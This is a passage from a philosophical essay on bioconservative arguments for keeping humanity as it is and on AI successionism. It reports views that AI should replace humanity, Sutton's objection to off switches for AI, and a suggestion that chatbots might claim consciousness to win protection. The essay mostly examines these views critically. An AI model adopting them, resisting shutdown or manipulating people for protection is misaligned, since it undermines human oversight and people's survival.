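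Grau replies that Williams had the everyday idea of humanity in mind, not the biologist's. Our silicon neighbours would still count as human in the everyday sense, because they have lived among us as human beings all along. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes Williams's argument less useful to bioconservatives. If loyalty extends to neighbours with no human cells, it could also extend to descendants with engineered bodies, provided they still shared a life with the people around them.

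Pugh and colleagues defend a weaker kind of loyalty, based on shared history. They think rescuers at a fire should save a benevolent alien rather than a permanently unconscious human, but may choose the human if the human is conscious. They compare this with choosing to save a brother from drowning, and admit that saving someone because of their race would be indefensible. If anything makes loyalty to humans different from loyalty to a race, they think it is that only other humans took part in the history through which our distinctive capacities developed. They allow such loyalty to count only after rescuers have met their duties to all persons, human or not, and they still worry that it may just be speciesism.

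### Keeping what already has value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but he thought that conservatives were right about one thing. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what has value even when something more valuable could replace it. Applied to human beings, his argument is:

1. A valuable thing can deserve to survive as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it contains.
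2. People can also have reason to keep a thing because of their own relation to it.
3. Both reasons apply to human beings, who are valuable creatures and who are also us.
4. Therefore, people have some reason to keep human beings as they are, even if something better could take their place.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, anyone who agreed to this would be treating *David* as a mere container of beauty. Cohen likewise would not want genetic engineers to eliminate every bad human trait, such as envy, because these traits are part of what makes people the creatures we cherish. He also found it ghastly to imagine a man gradually replacing his flesh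 with perfect artificial parts.

The statue example may show less than Cohen needs. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* when he has a better idea for the same material. Destroying *Eve* then seems much less bad than destroying *David*, although both exist and both are beautiful. People seem to want to protect *David*'s long history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants the best results can also count historical significance as a value, and so explain many of Cohen's cases without his principle. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason for keeping things to psychological attachment, because losing what they are attached to hurts people. If Quigley is right, people today have a reason to keep the human body they know, but descendants who have grown up with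 different bodies may not.

The main objection is that something can be improved without being replaced. A woman who helps her husband overcome his pathological envy is being loyal to him, unlike an adulterer, who replaces a spouse. Parents love their children as they are and still try to improve them. Cohen said he wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. The college is still All Souls even though it has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries.

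Cohen could reply that some alterations are so large that they amount to replacement. Pugh and colleagues agree, and call a change "organic" if it keeps enough continuity of form and function to preserve people's sense of a shared heritage. Speed alone doesn't decide whether a change is organic. A glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle would spoil the college even if it took decades to build, while electricians could wire the college in a week without harm. Pugh and colleagues admit that "organic" is hard to define, and suggest that some radical changes could not be organic if they happened quickly. They would consider it too radical to make all future babies female, a proposal the philosopher Robert Sparrow has discussed.

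It is also unclear what Cohen's argument is meant to preserve. We can cherish living people as particular things, but not future people, who do not exist yet. The argument would cover future generations if humanity itself were a single existing thing, as it is on Ghiselin and Hull's theory of species. But a species in their sense can change enormously without ceasing to exist, so on this reading Cohen's argument supports keeping the lineage more than keeping people as they are now.

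### Experiences that have value for humans

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar does not oppose all enhancement. As *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) points out, he had defended a liberal form of eugenics in an earlier book. Agar (2010), in *Humanity's End*, argues only against radical enhancement:

1. Some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but not for members of another.
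2. Much of what human beings value most is of this kind.
3. Radical enhancement could turn people into beings for whom these things no longer have value.
4. Therefore, people have a strong reason to remain human.

A close game of chess, for example, can delight two ordinary players but would bore a being that saw every line of play at a glance. Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), argues that an enhancement does not always become more valuable as it raises a capacity further. Past a certain point, it may remove the difficulty that made an activity interesting.

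One objection is that posthumans would have pleasures of their own, perhaps much greater ones. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and it would have been a pity to refuse. Like Walker, Bostrom and Ord also compare enhancement with growing up, which nobody thinks is bad for children.

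A species-relativist can reply that literature has value for us, not for *Australopithecus*, and that we are naturally glad they changed because we judge the change by the values it produced. The disagreement is then about whether someone can have reason to want a good that they cannot yet appreciate. Ordinary education suggests that they can. People often take up opera or mathematics because they trust that they will come to love it. But they can talk to people who already do, and they keep most of their old pleasures. Someone considering radical enhancement would be giving up much more and might have nobody to ask.

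The argument applies best to people who would undergo the change themselves. A child born posthuman would never have had ordinary human pleasures to lose. Its parents might be sorry that they could not share those pleasures with it. That is a reason for them to hesitate, but it does not show that the child's life would be worse.

Agar's reliance on species is also awkward because, as Bostrom said, the biological concept may not capture what people value. Someone who lived for a thousand years might lose many of the experiences that depend on a short life and still be able to have children with ordinary people. Agar needs a rough range of human capacities within which human pleasures make sense, and this range does not have to match the boundary of a species.

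### Human nature as the basis of dignity

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, worries less about pleasures than about rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he asks what entitles everyone to the same basic respect, however clever, strong or attractive they are. He calls the answer Factor X:

1. People have equal dignity because they share an essential human quality, Factor X.
2. Factor X is not one capacity, such as reason or language, but a whole made up of many human capacities.
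3. This whole depends on the genetic endowment that human beings share.
4. Therefore, changing that endowment puts equal dignity at risk.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reaches a similar conclusion in *The Future of Human Nature*, although he does not rely on a hidden essence. He argues that people can treat one another as moral equals only if they already understand themselves as beings who direct their own lives and who are born, not manufactured. He calls this shared self-understanding the ethics of the species. His best-known worry is that parents who chose a child's genes would undermine this self-understanding, because the child would become partly someone else's product.

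The philosopher Allen Buchanan answers that human nature contains bad things as well as good. If it includes cruelty and a readiness to despise outsiders, then showing that a trait is human is not enough to show that it is worth keeping. Conservatives are poorly placed to dispute this because, according to *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, they traditionally regard human beings as selfish, impulsive and resistant to moral education. The paper reports that some critics think political conservatives should therefore welcome a technology that might help.

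Fukuyama replies that good and bad traits depend on each other. He has argued that people who never felt jealousy would not feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. This may be true of some traits, but it would have to be true of nearly all of them to rule out every improvement. Buchanan doubts that human traits are so closely connected. People already differ a lot in how jealous they are, and the least jealous are not obviously the least loving.

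Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to basic respect, from dignity as a quality that someone can have more or less of, such as nobility of character. He argues that posthumans could have both, and that people would not lose their own moral status by recognising that of posthumans. People have extended full moral status to groups they once excluded, and could do so again. A hunter-gatherer might already regard people with aeroplanes and antibiotics as posthuman, but these inventions have not taken away anyone's dignity. Blackford adds that moral status already does not match species membership, since a human embryo at its earliest stage has no nervous system and cannot reason, choose or suffer.

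These replies do not fully answer Fukuyama's political worry that enhanced people will claim superior rights. Savulescu treats moral status as a matter of degree and concedes, in a passage that Grau quotes, that on such a view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". Buchanan instead thinks that moral status has a threshold, which anyone with the capacities of a person is above, and that further capacities add nothing. If everyone accepted the threshold view, ordinary humans would have little to fear from posthumans, but philosophers cannot guarantee that the powerful will accept it. So Fukuyama has a reason to oppose a division between enhanced and unenhanced people, but less reason to oppose a change that everyone shares.

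### The people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler does not start from human nature at all. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. As in his story of worldwide infertility, they would die no sooner than otherwise, but Scheffler expects that many of them would lose interest in much of what they do. By "the afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. His afterlife conjecture can be set out like this:

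1. Many activities, such as medical research and the keeping of traditions, make sense to people partly because others will live on to benefit from them or continue them.
2. If nobody were going to live on, people would lose much of their confidence that such activities were worthwhile.
3. Therefore, people who care about these activities have reason to want others to live after them.

Scheffler acknowledges that his claim about how people would react is a guess, and two philosophers who comment on the lectures in the same book doubt parts of it. Harry Frankfurt argues that music and friendship would be as valuable as ever in a doomed world. Susan Wolf suggests that people might recover from their despair and find that caring for one another still mattered. Another difficulty is that humanity is certain to end at some point, yet few people lose heart over that. Scheffler can reply that a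 distant end leaves most projects worthwhile, since a cure for cancer is well worth finding if it helps people for ten thousand years, though not if it arrives a month before the asteroid.

Whether our successors have to be human depends on which projects we hope will outlast us. A cancer researcher needs successors with bodies that can get cancer. A composer needs listeners who can hear and be moved, and a mathematician needs only someone who can follow a proof. Someone who hopes for great-grandchildren needs descendants, and even excellent machines would not be a substitute. A person whose projects are all like the mathematician's could be satisfied with AI successors, if the AI cared about proofs and did not merely store them.

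Even people who want human successors need them only for as long as their projects last. A composer may hope for an audience in one or two hundred years, but few depend on having one in the year 50,000. If each generation has such hopes only for the next few generations, every generation can be satisfied while humanity slowly changes beyond recognition. In Parfit's terms, the afterlife conjecture supports continuity over the long run, but connectedness only with people who will live fairly soon.

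### The reversal test

Opponents of enhancement may prefer whatever they are used to. In a study Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and only 5.8% chose the other group's. Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias, and they use their reversal test to detect it.

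The trait they discuss at greatest length is intelligence. Suppose that someone thinks a safe, affordable treatment that made everybody slightly more intelligent would do more harm than good. People might become bored more easily, or invent worse weapons. The test then has three steps:

1. Ask whether making everybody slightly *less* intelligent would do more good than harm. Almost nobody thinks so.
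2. Point out what follows. If a small change in either direction would make things worse, the present level must be a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and just below it.
3. Ask for an explanation. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were. Someone who can't explain the coincidence has reason to suspect status quo bias.

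Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons for keeping human intelligence at its present level. One is that evolution has already found the best level. But evolution selects for having descendants, not for happiness, and it shaped us in a world without books, plentiful food or caesarean sections. Another is the disruption of changing over, such as rewriting school lessons, but people would go through this once and benefit permanently. A third is risk, to which they reply that more intelligent people might also prevent disasters. The last is that there is no duty to create better-off people, only to benefit those who exist. They reply that existing people would benefit from being a little more intelligent themselves, just as they would be harmed if swallowing lead paint made them less intelligent.

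Bostrom and Ord offer a double reversal test for anyone still unsure. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists offer a gene therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and most people would accept it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to put more poison in the water to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy with no poison in the water, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking it then would have been good too.

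The test doesn't support every change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious benefit, so the present average height can pass. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. This concession is important because many bioconservatives object mainly to radical enhancement. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought, and that they missed one way of passing it.

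Williams and Scheffler have little trouble with the test, because neither claims that any human trait is at its best level. A person can be loyal to an imperfect species, and a composer can want an audience without caring whether the listeners are slightly more or less intelligent than people today. Agar also passes, because he does not object to a small increase in intelligence. He argues that a very large change in either direction could be bad because human pleasures suit beings with roughly human capacities.

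Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo can be rational if it contains something valuable that any change would damage. Humanity would lose some of its existing ways of life if it became either more or less intelligent, so Cohen can use this argument to explain why he opposes both changes. Nebel considers this only a partial defence of Cohen, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss.

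The double reversal test is harder for Cohen. By the time the poison begins to disappear, people have lived for years at their old level of intelligence, and their ways of life are as valuable as ever, so his principle gives them some reason to keep the poison in the water. He can say that this reason is weak and that other considerations outweigh it. But then it would presumably be just as weak if nobody had poisoned the water, so it could not support strong opposition to a modest enhancement.

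Fukuyama's argument is only partly convincing. If he holds that the present mixture of human traits is the best available, he must explain why neither a little more aggression nor a little less would improve it. His claim that good and bad traits depend on each other is too general to explain this. His worry about equality is a stronger argument. Bostrom and Ord admit that inequality increases if someone of average welfare becomes either better or worse off, so that person's present level of welfare is a local optimum for equality. But this explanation works only when some people change and others do not.

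Bostrom and Ord would ask Habermas whether it would be better if each generation had *less* influence over the next. Michael Sandel, an American philosopher who thinks that parents should be open to whatever children they get, seems willing to say yes, so he passes their test. Habermas would have to reply that choosing genes is a new kind of influence, not just more of the old kind, and he passes too if he can defend that distinction.

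### How much change the arguments permit

Most of these arguments are reasons not to replace an existing thing with a better one. They are much weaker reasons to leave the original unchanged, and none of them supports keeping every human trait as it is.

Williams's argument counts against handing the world over to superior beings, whether aliens or machines, but not against people altering themselves. He warned that hopes for self-improvement can come close to self-hatred, but someone who wants to be less envious need not hate what they are, any more than someone who takes up exercise does. The argument leaves room for such changes as long as people could still think of the altered beings as part of the same "we".

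Cohen's argument permits any change that is organic in the sense that Pugh and colleagues describe, and it can even support some enhancements. Ageing destroys memory, hearing and strength, so a drug that prevented these losses would conserve things people value. The argument also allows larger changes if enough is at stake. Cohen held that justice always overrides the conservative bias, and Pugh and colleagues point out that his own egalitarianism could require genetic enhancement for people born with fewer talents.

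Agar permits moderate enhancement, which could include giving everyone Einstein's intellect and Calment's lifespan. He thinks further changes would need a strong justification, but he does not think they are always wrong.

Fukuyama and Habermas are stricter in practice. Fukuyama wants governments to allow treatment of disease and restrict enhancement, and Habermas would accept genetic intervention to prevent serious illnesses, where doctors can presume that the future person would agree. Someone who shared their concern for equality could still accept quite large enhancements if everyone received them and people continued to treat one another as equals.

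Scheffler's argument permits the most change, because it sets no fixed limit on what distant descendants may be like. Each generation needs the next to care about at least some of what it leaves unfinished.

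## Reasons to value what successors carry forward

If people need successors mainly to carry on unfinished work, those successors may not have to be human. Transhumanists and successionists both accept this. Transhumanists usually hope that people alive today, or their children, will become posthuman themselves, while successionists would let AI take humanity's place.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

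Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman. He considers three kinds of capacity: staying healthy and active, thinking (which for him includes enjoying music and jokes), and enjoying life and responding to it with fitting emotions. He does not consider what the change would cost or how it would affect society.

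In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a posthuman life may be a value even for the many people who would say they don't want one. He borrows David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. Children often can't see why adults care so much about romantic love, though many of them will come to treasure it. Bostrom thinks adults may be in the same position with emotions that no human brain can yet have. If he is right, people who became posthuman would be pursuing ideals they already had rather than adopting alien ones.

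Lewis's theory makes this possible but doesn't show that it is true. For evidence, Bostrom looks at what people already seek. In one survey he cites, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or more. When the survey then asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that people took the first question as a chance to show that they had come to terms with death, while the second felt more like a real choice. In another study, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

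These figures suggest that people want more life than they admit. They are weaker evidence that people want to become posthuman, because Jeanne Calment reached 122 without any new technology. Bostrom's standard requires full vigour, so wanting to be as fit at 150 as at thirty would count, but neither question covered that.

On thinking, Bostrom relies more on anecdote, as he admits. Gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, though he grants that some may have become good because they were unusually keen to begin with. Extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value as people get better, unlike an extra hundred dollars, which means less to a millionaire than to a pauper. Bostrom finds it implausible that the value of more ability would stop growing exactly at the top of the present human range. Agar's example of a being too clever to enjoy chess counts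 against Bostrom's view.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. The tribe could reasonably expect to find something valuable there, and Bostrom thinks the same of the huge range of lives that human brains and lifespans rule out. But a territory that large probably also contains swamps, so the tribe has a good reason to send scouts but not yet a reason to move. Bostrom recommends careful, incremental exploration, partly because people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the options better.

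Even if posthuman lives are better, it may not be good for a particular person to have one. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs would gain nothing from a process that wiped out his memories, aims and personality and put Haydn's in their place. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could be different because people could keep much of what they have. He gives seven conditions under which the case for survival is strongest:

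- The change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- It happens gradually, over a long period.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new capacities leave room to use the old ones from time to time.
- The person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires.
- They keep many of their relationships.
- The change fits their life story and their idea of themselves.

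Only two of these, gradualness and choice, concern how the change happens. The other five limit how different the person may be at the end. Someone who met all seven would keep much of what Parfit calls connectedness, which slow and voluntary change doesn't guarantee by itself. Bostrom doesn't think every condition is necessary. He says we shouldn't hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. He allows for exceptions, such as a Mr Bloggs who has committed himself never to act against his wife's deepest wishes, one of which is that he stay human.

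The conditions matter less for later generations. A child born posthuman has no earlier self to preserve, and Bostrom adds that people may prefer their successors to be posthuman because the successors' lives would be better. But he does not think this would justify getting rid of anyone. He says it would be a grave wrong to painlessly kill all six billion people then alive and replace them with six billion very similar ones, because "human beings are not disposable". He wants as many existing people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, and he wants the technology soon because 150,000 people die every day without that chance.

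### Vaccari's objection

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Vaccari calls this case the Posthuman Beneficence Argument, the argument that people should aim at posthumanity because posthuman lives will be better. He thinks it depends on a standard of value that nobody has supplied. We need some way of comparing lives to say that one is better than another. We also need enough shared values to agree on what counts as better before we can recommend posthuman life to humanity in general.

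Vaccari examines four foundations he finds in Bostrom's writings. One is comparing the lives a person might lead. It is clearly better to live to eighty with love and achievements than to die at fifteen, poor, lonely and in pain. Vaccari accepts such comparisons in particular cases but doubts that together they support a forecast. Parents might reasonably choose a child with better spatial reasoning, but they can't know what that child would choose for the next generation, or the one after.

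Another reason is the intrinsic value of capacities such as memory. Most of us would like a slightly better memory even if it gave us no advantage over others. Vaccari replies that memory being good does not mean more memory is always better, and that having a capacity does not guarantee a good life. He borrows an example from Allen Buchanan and colleagues, in which Cynthia has great empathy and emotional intelligence and might have been a kind social worker, but uses these traits to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retired people.

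Bostrom also appeals to values that most people share, and Vaccari asks who these people are. In one passage, Bostrom describes how "we" drive cars, buy food in supermarkets, vote in national elections and know that the universe is about 13.7 billion years old. Vaccari says this description fits only a small part of the world's population, mainly wealthy, educated people in rich countries. He adds that transhumanism has had little influence in Latin America and a mostly negative or indifferent reception in Japan and other Asian countries.

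Vaccari thinks the remaining option, Lewis's theory, would count too many things as valuable. He takes an example from Agar, who imagines posthumans with a keen sense of smell enjoying the scent of dog excrement. Perhaps we would enjoy it too if we had their noses, but this hardly gives parents a reason to engineer that liking into their children. Bostrom needs a way to tell which unfamiliar pleasures are worth having, and knowing that we would like them if we had them does not provide one.

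The objection is stronger against some of Bostrom's claims than others. He says only that *some* posthuman lives would be good for *most* people, and admits that new information could defeat his argument. We don't need a universal theory of value to believe that an extra fifty years of good health would benefit most people, just as doctors don't need one to treat pain. But Bostrom also wants society to hurry, and a programme for everyone requires more confidence about its results. Vaccari notes that voluntary choices could lead to outcomes people never wanted. If fifty people out of a hundred enhance themselves to compete for jobs, the other fifty may have to do the same.

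Vaccari applies his conclusion to both supporters and opponents of enhancement. If nobody can say what posthuman life would be like, a prediction that it will be dreadful is not a good reason to forbid enhancement either. He would judge each intervention on its own merits, as Bostrom and Savulescu have also recommended.

### Machines as children and heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further than most transhumanists. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes his 1987 prediction that machines would surpass everything we know, and that we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Moravec also expected human minds to move into machines, but he did not think that humanity's heirs, whom he called "mind children", had to begin as humans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1994 that robots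 would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on how machines learn, uses the comparison with children to argue against controlling AI. An October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces a passage in which Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essay's writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

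Like nostalgebraist's talk of heirs, the comparison of AIs to children draws on parents' readiness to leave the world to their children. But children normally inherit from parents whose deaths they didn't cause. Loving her son doesn't commit a mother to letting him kill the neighbours, and societies restrain dangerous adults even though they are all someone's children. Sutton is right that it would be terrible to have an off switch for a child. Whether it would be terrible to have one for an AI depends on whether the AI has a life that can go well or badly, which calling it a child doesn't establish.

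Larry Page and Musk disagreed about loyalty to the species. At Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark remembers Page calling the step to digital life "natural and desirable". Page's accusation resembles Singer's, but Singer objects to ignoring the interests of creatures that can suffer, so the accusation would apply to Musk only if digital beings had such interests. Calling the step natural also doesn't show that it is desirable, since many natural things, such as smallpox, are not.

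Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. In a scientific version of the appeal to nature, he claims that the laws of thermodynamics favour matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. Even if he is right about the physics, it does not follow that people should help, just as the fact that hot coffee naturally cools does not oblige anyone to let it cool.

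Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has the most developed argument. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and reported his talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity now carries. He said AI might carry it much further, and have experiences of bliss and kinds of value that people could never dream of. If so, he suggested, we should let it.

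The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel he hoped AI would direct its own merger with humans, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella called him brave for coming.

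The researcher's consolation depends on what the AI does with the writing. A composer who hopes for an audience would get little comfort from an AI that only stored the music.

Samuel makes a different objection, which is close to Bernard Williams's. She argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to us. This gives people a reason to resist Faggella's plan but doesn't refute it, because Faggella can reply that a conscious successor would be valuable to itself.

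The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, says that few people hold such beliefs but that they occupy "stations of great influence". In October 2026 Musk seemed to move closer to Page's position when he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though he did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

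Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "successionism" is too narrow because it hides transhumanists who reject replacement by AI but still want posthuman versions of themselves to supplant the species.

A more cautious version treats AI as a fallback. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça consider AI heirs for the case in which human extinction has become unavoidable. A childless woman may leave her house to a friend without thinking that friends are as good as children. Similarly, even people who value lineage could accept a machine heir as better than none. But people would have to build the heirs before they died out, perhaps before they knew that they would, and machines able to run the world without humans might themselves cause human extinction.

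### Alexander's requirements for a successor

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asks what an AI would have to be like for him to accept it as a successor. He begins with two scenarios. In the optimistic one, people and AIs live together peacefully for a while, some merge, and the machines and cyborgs then settle the galaxy. They remember humanity fondly, argue about politics, and make art as incomprehensible to us as James Joyce would be to a caveman. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, and lists the features that would make him consider the outcome a catastrophe or basically fine.

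The first thing successors might carry forward is consciousness. If it is a basic feature of processing information, anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it. But if only a few kinds of information processing produce it, the universe could fill up with intelligence without any experience. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing similar. This is a reason for doubt, but not a strong one, since a feature that accompanies consciousness in brains may not be necessary elsewhere.

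Faggella needs this requirement as much as Alexander does. If the flame is what matters, passing it to a machine that feels nothing would put it out. Even a person who accepted all of Faggella's argument would have a strong reason to wait, before handing over, until someone could tell whether the machine was conscious.

The next requirement is individuation. Alexander would be happier with a society of distinct beings than with a single mind. Companies run millions of copies of the same model at once, but it isn't obvious whether copies working together would be more like a nation or a hive. Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness might not mind either way, but someone who hopes successors will have friendship and politics has to care, because both require more than one party.

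Successors may not keep all of art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI built only to make paperclips would still study physics to make better ones, but it would have no such reason to write songs. Alexander suspects that much human art comes from a drive to impress others, and that music is an accidental by-product of how the brain works. Competition could remove both the drive and the by-product from an AI built ruthlessly for one purpose. However intelligent it was, such an AI would then keep the parts of culture that are useful for other things and lose those that people enjoy for their own sake.

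Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI, but Alexander doubts this would work. Surgeons could already implant swords or guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this, and a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand. A real merger would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. The merger might not last, either. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

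Alexander would hesitate even if an AI met every requirement. To explain why, he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes, and they are more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Larry Page would fight them. It would be very odd to call this speciesism, just as it would be odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating people's rights to life, liberty and property, and their willingness to do so suggests that they are not so superior after all.

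This answer is more useful than loyalty to the species because it doesn't require anyone to prefer humans, so a fair-minded alien could accept it. But it is an objection only to force. In the optimistic story, one way humanity ends is that people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of machines. That could happen without violating anyone's rights, yet those who value lineage would still think something had gone badly wrong.

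### Giving up control and giving up experience

Critics of successionism distinguish two forms of it. Control successionism is the view that AI, not humans, should steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that the universe could be as good as it is now, or better, with only AIs left to experience it.

Someone can hold the first view without the second. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports with dismay that Alexander has since written that all we should tell a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and benevolence is "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Such an AI might well arrange for people to flourish. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found similar ideas among people in San Francisco, many of whom see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man who builds AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that it was not his preference,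 but he could see no other option and it was much better than everyone dying.

In this remark he makes a forecast and ranks two evils, but he does not argue that machines ought to rule. People can easily overlook the future he describes if they ask only whether humanity will survive. Under a benevolent AI, people could have human bodies, unbroken descent, concerts and happy lives for a million years, but no say in any important decision. Mild forms of AI rule are less troubling. An AI that provably could not take bribes might run a tax office better than people do, and voters could still decide what the taxes should be.

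One critic of experiential successionism asks you to imagine enjoying a walk in a forest when a stranger offers you something "forestier". You say that you like real plants because they grow, smell good, rustle in the wind and shelter insects. The stranger promises plastic plants that do all of this and more, and calls your attachment to real ones backward. Most people would feel that the stranger had missed something, even if they couldn't say what. We are no better at listing everything good about love or happiness, so a machine that maximised the items on our list might destroy whatever we had left off.

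The most popular scientific candidates for ultimate value, such as complexity and entropy, give implausible results when maximized. Random noise is maximally complex on one standard definition, and entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into gas. Faggella avoids these results by using his own term, "potentia", but the term helps only if he can say what it refers to.

One reader of the forest story objected that plastic plants are a bad idea of a better forest. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old redwoods on America's West Coast, and a fungus has all but wiped out the American chestnut in the East. The reader thought that bringing back the giant trees would be an improvement, and that a new kind of forest might be too, with glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes and redwoods that bore peaches. But they would not want every forest to be like this, because variety is also valuable. This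 is a good answer to anyone who thinks the original must always be best. The reader also concedes much of what the critic wanted, since people who like the new forest can keep the old ones, whereas replacing humanity would leave no original humanity to return to.

Another reader rejected the idea that distant human descendants are "us" and AIs are "them". This reader felt no more attached to a human civilisation ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and expected neither to hold values especially close to present ones. This is a serious point for people who value traits, because if our descendants share none of those traits and an AI shares most of them, the AI has the better claim to count as "us". People who value lineage can reply that they never valued descendants for their similarity to us.

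The descendants may also be less foreign than this reader expects, as McKenzie argued against nostalgebraist, unless genetic engineering changes them. The successionists at Faggella's symposium were not discussing a future as distant as the year 12,000. If AI replaced humanity this century, it would displace living people and their children, and indifference to remote descendants has no bearing on that.

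The critic also says that people don't have to prove that their goals, such as having grandchildren, are best for the universe. A reader answered that anyone can use this defence, including AI developers and a powerful AI that wants to take over. The reader argued that without a standard for judging goals, the strongest side wins, but that a machine might meet such a standard better than we do. Alexander's point about rights offers an answer. A woman is entitled to keep her house without showing that her life is better than a burglar's, and this doesn't entitle her to take the burglar's house.

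### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, another critic, focuses more on why successionism spreads than on whether it is true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he starts from the discomfort of people who know the arguments that AI might destroy humanity but keep building it. They want to think of themselves as good. Like many others, they find it sad that machines may soon surpass human achievements, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. He argues that a story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir eases all these tensions, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes and the end of humanity as progress.

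Kulveit thinks that such a story can build on existing ideas. Disgust at human cruelty makes our disappearance seem less tragic. The long campaign to extend moral concern to excluded groups makes preferring humans sound bigoted. AIs might spread the story themselves, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win people's sympathy and protection.

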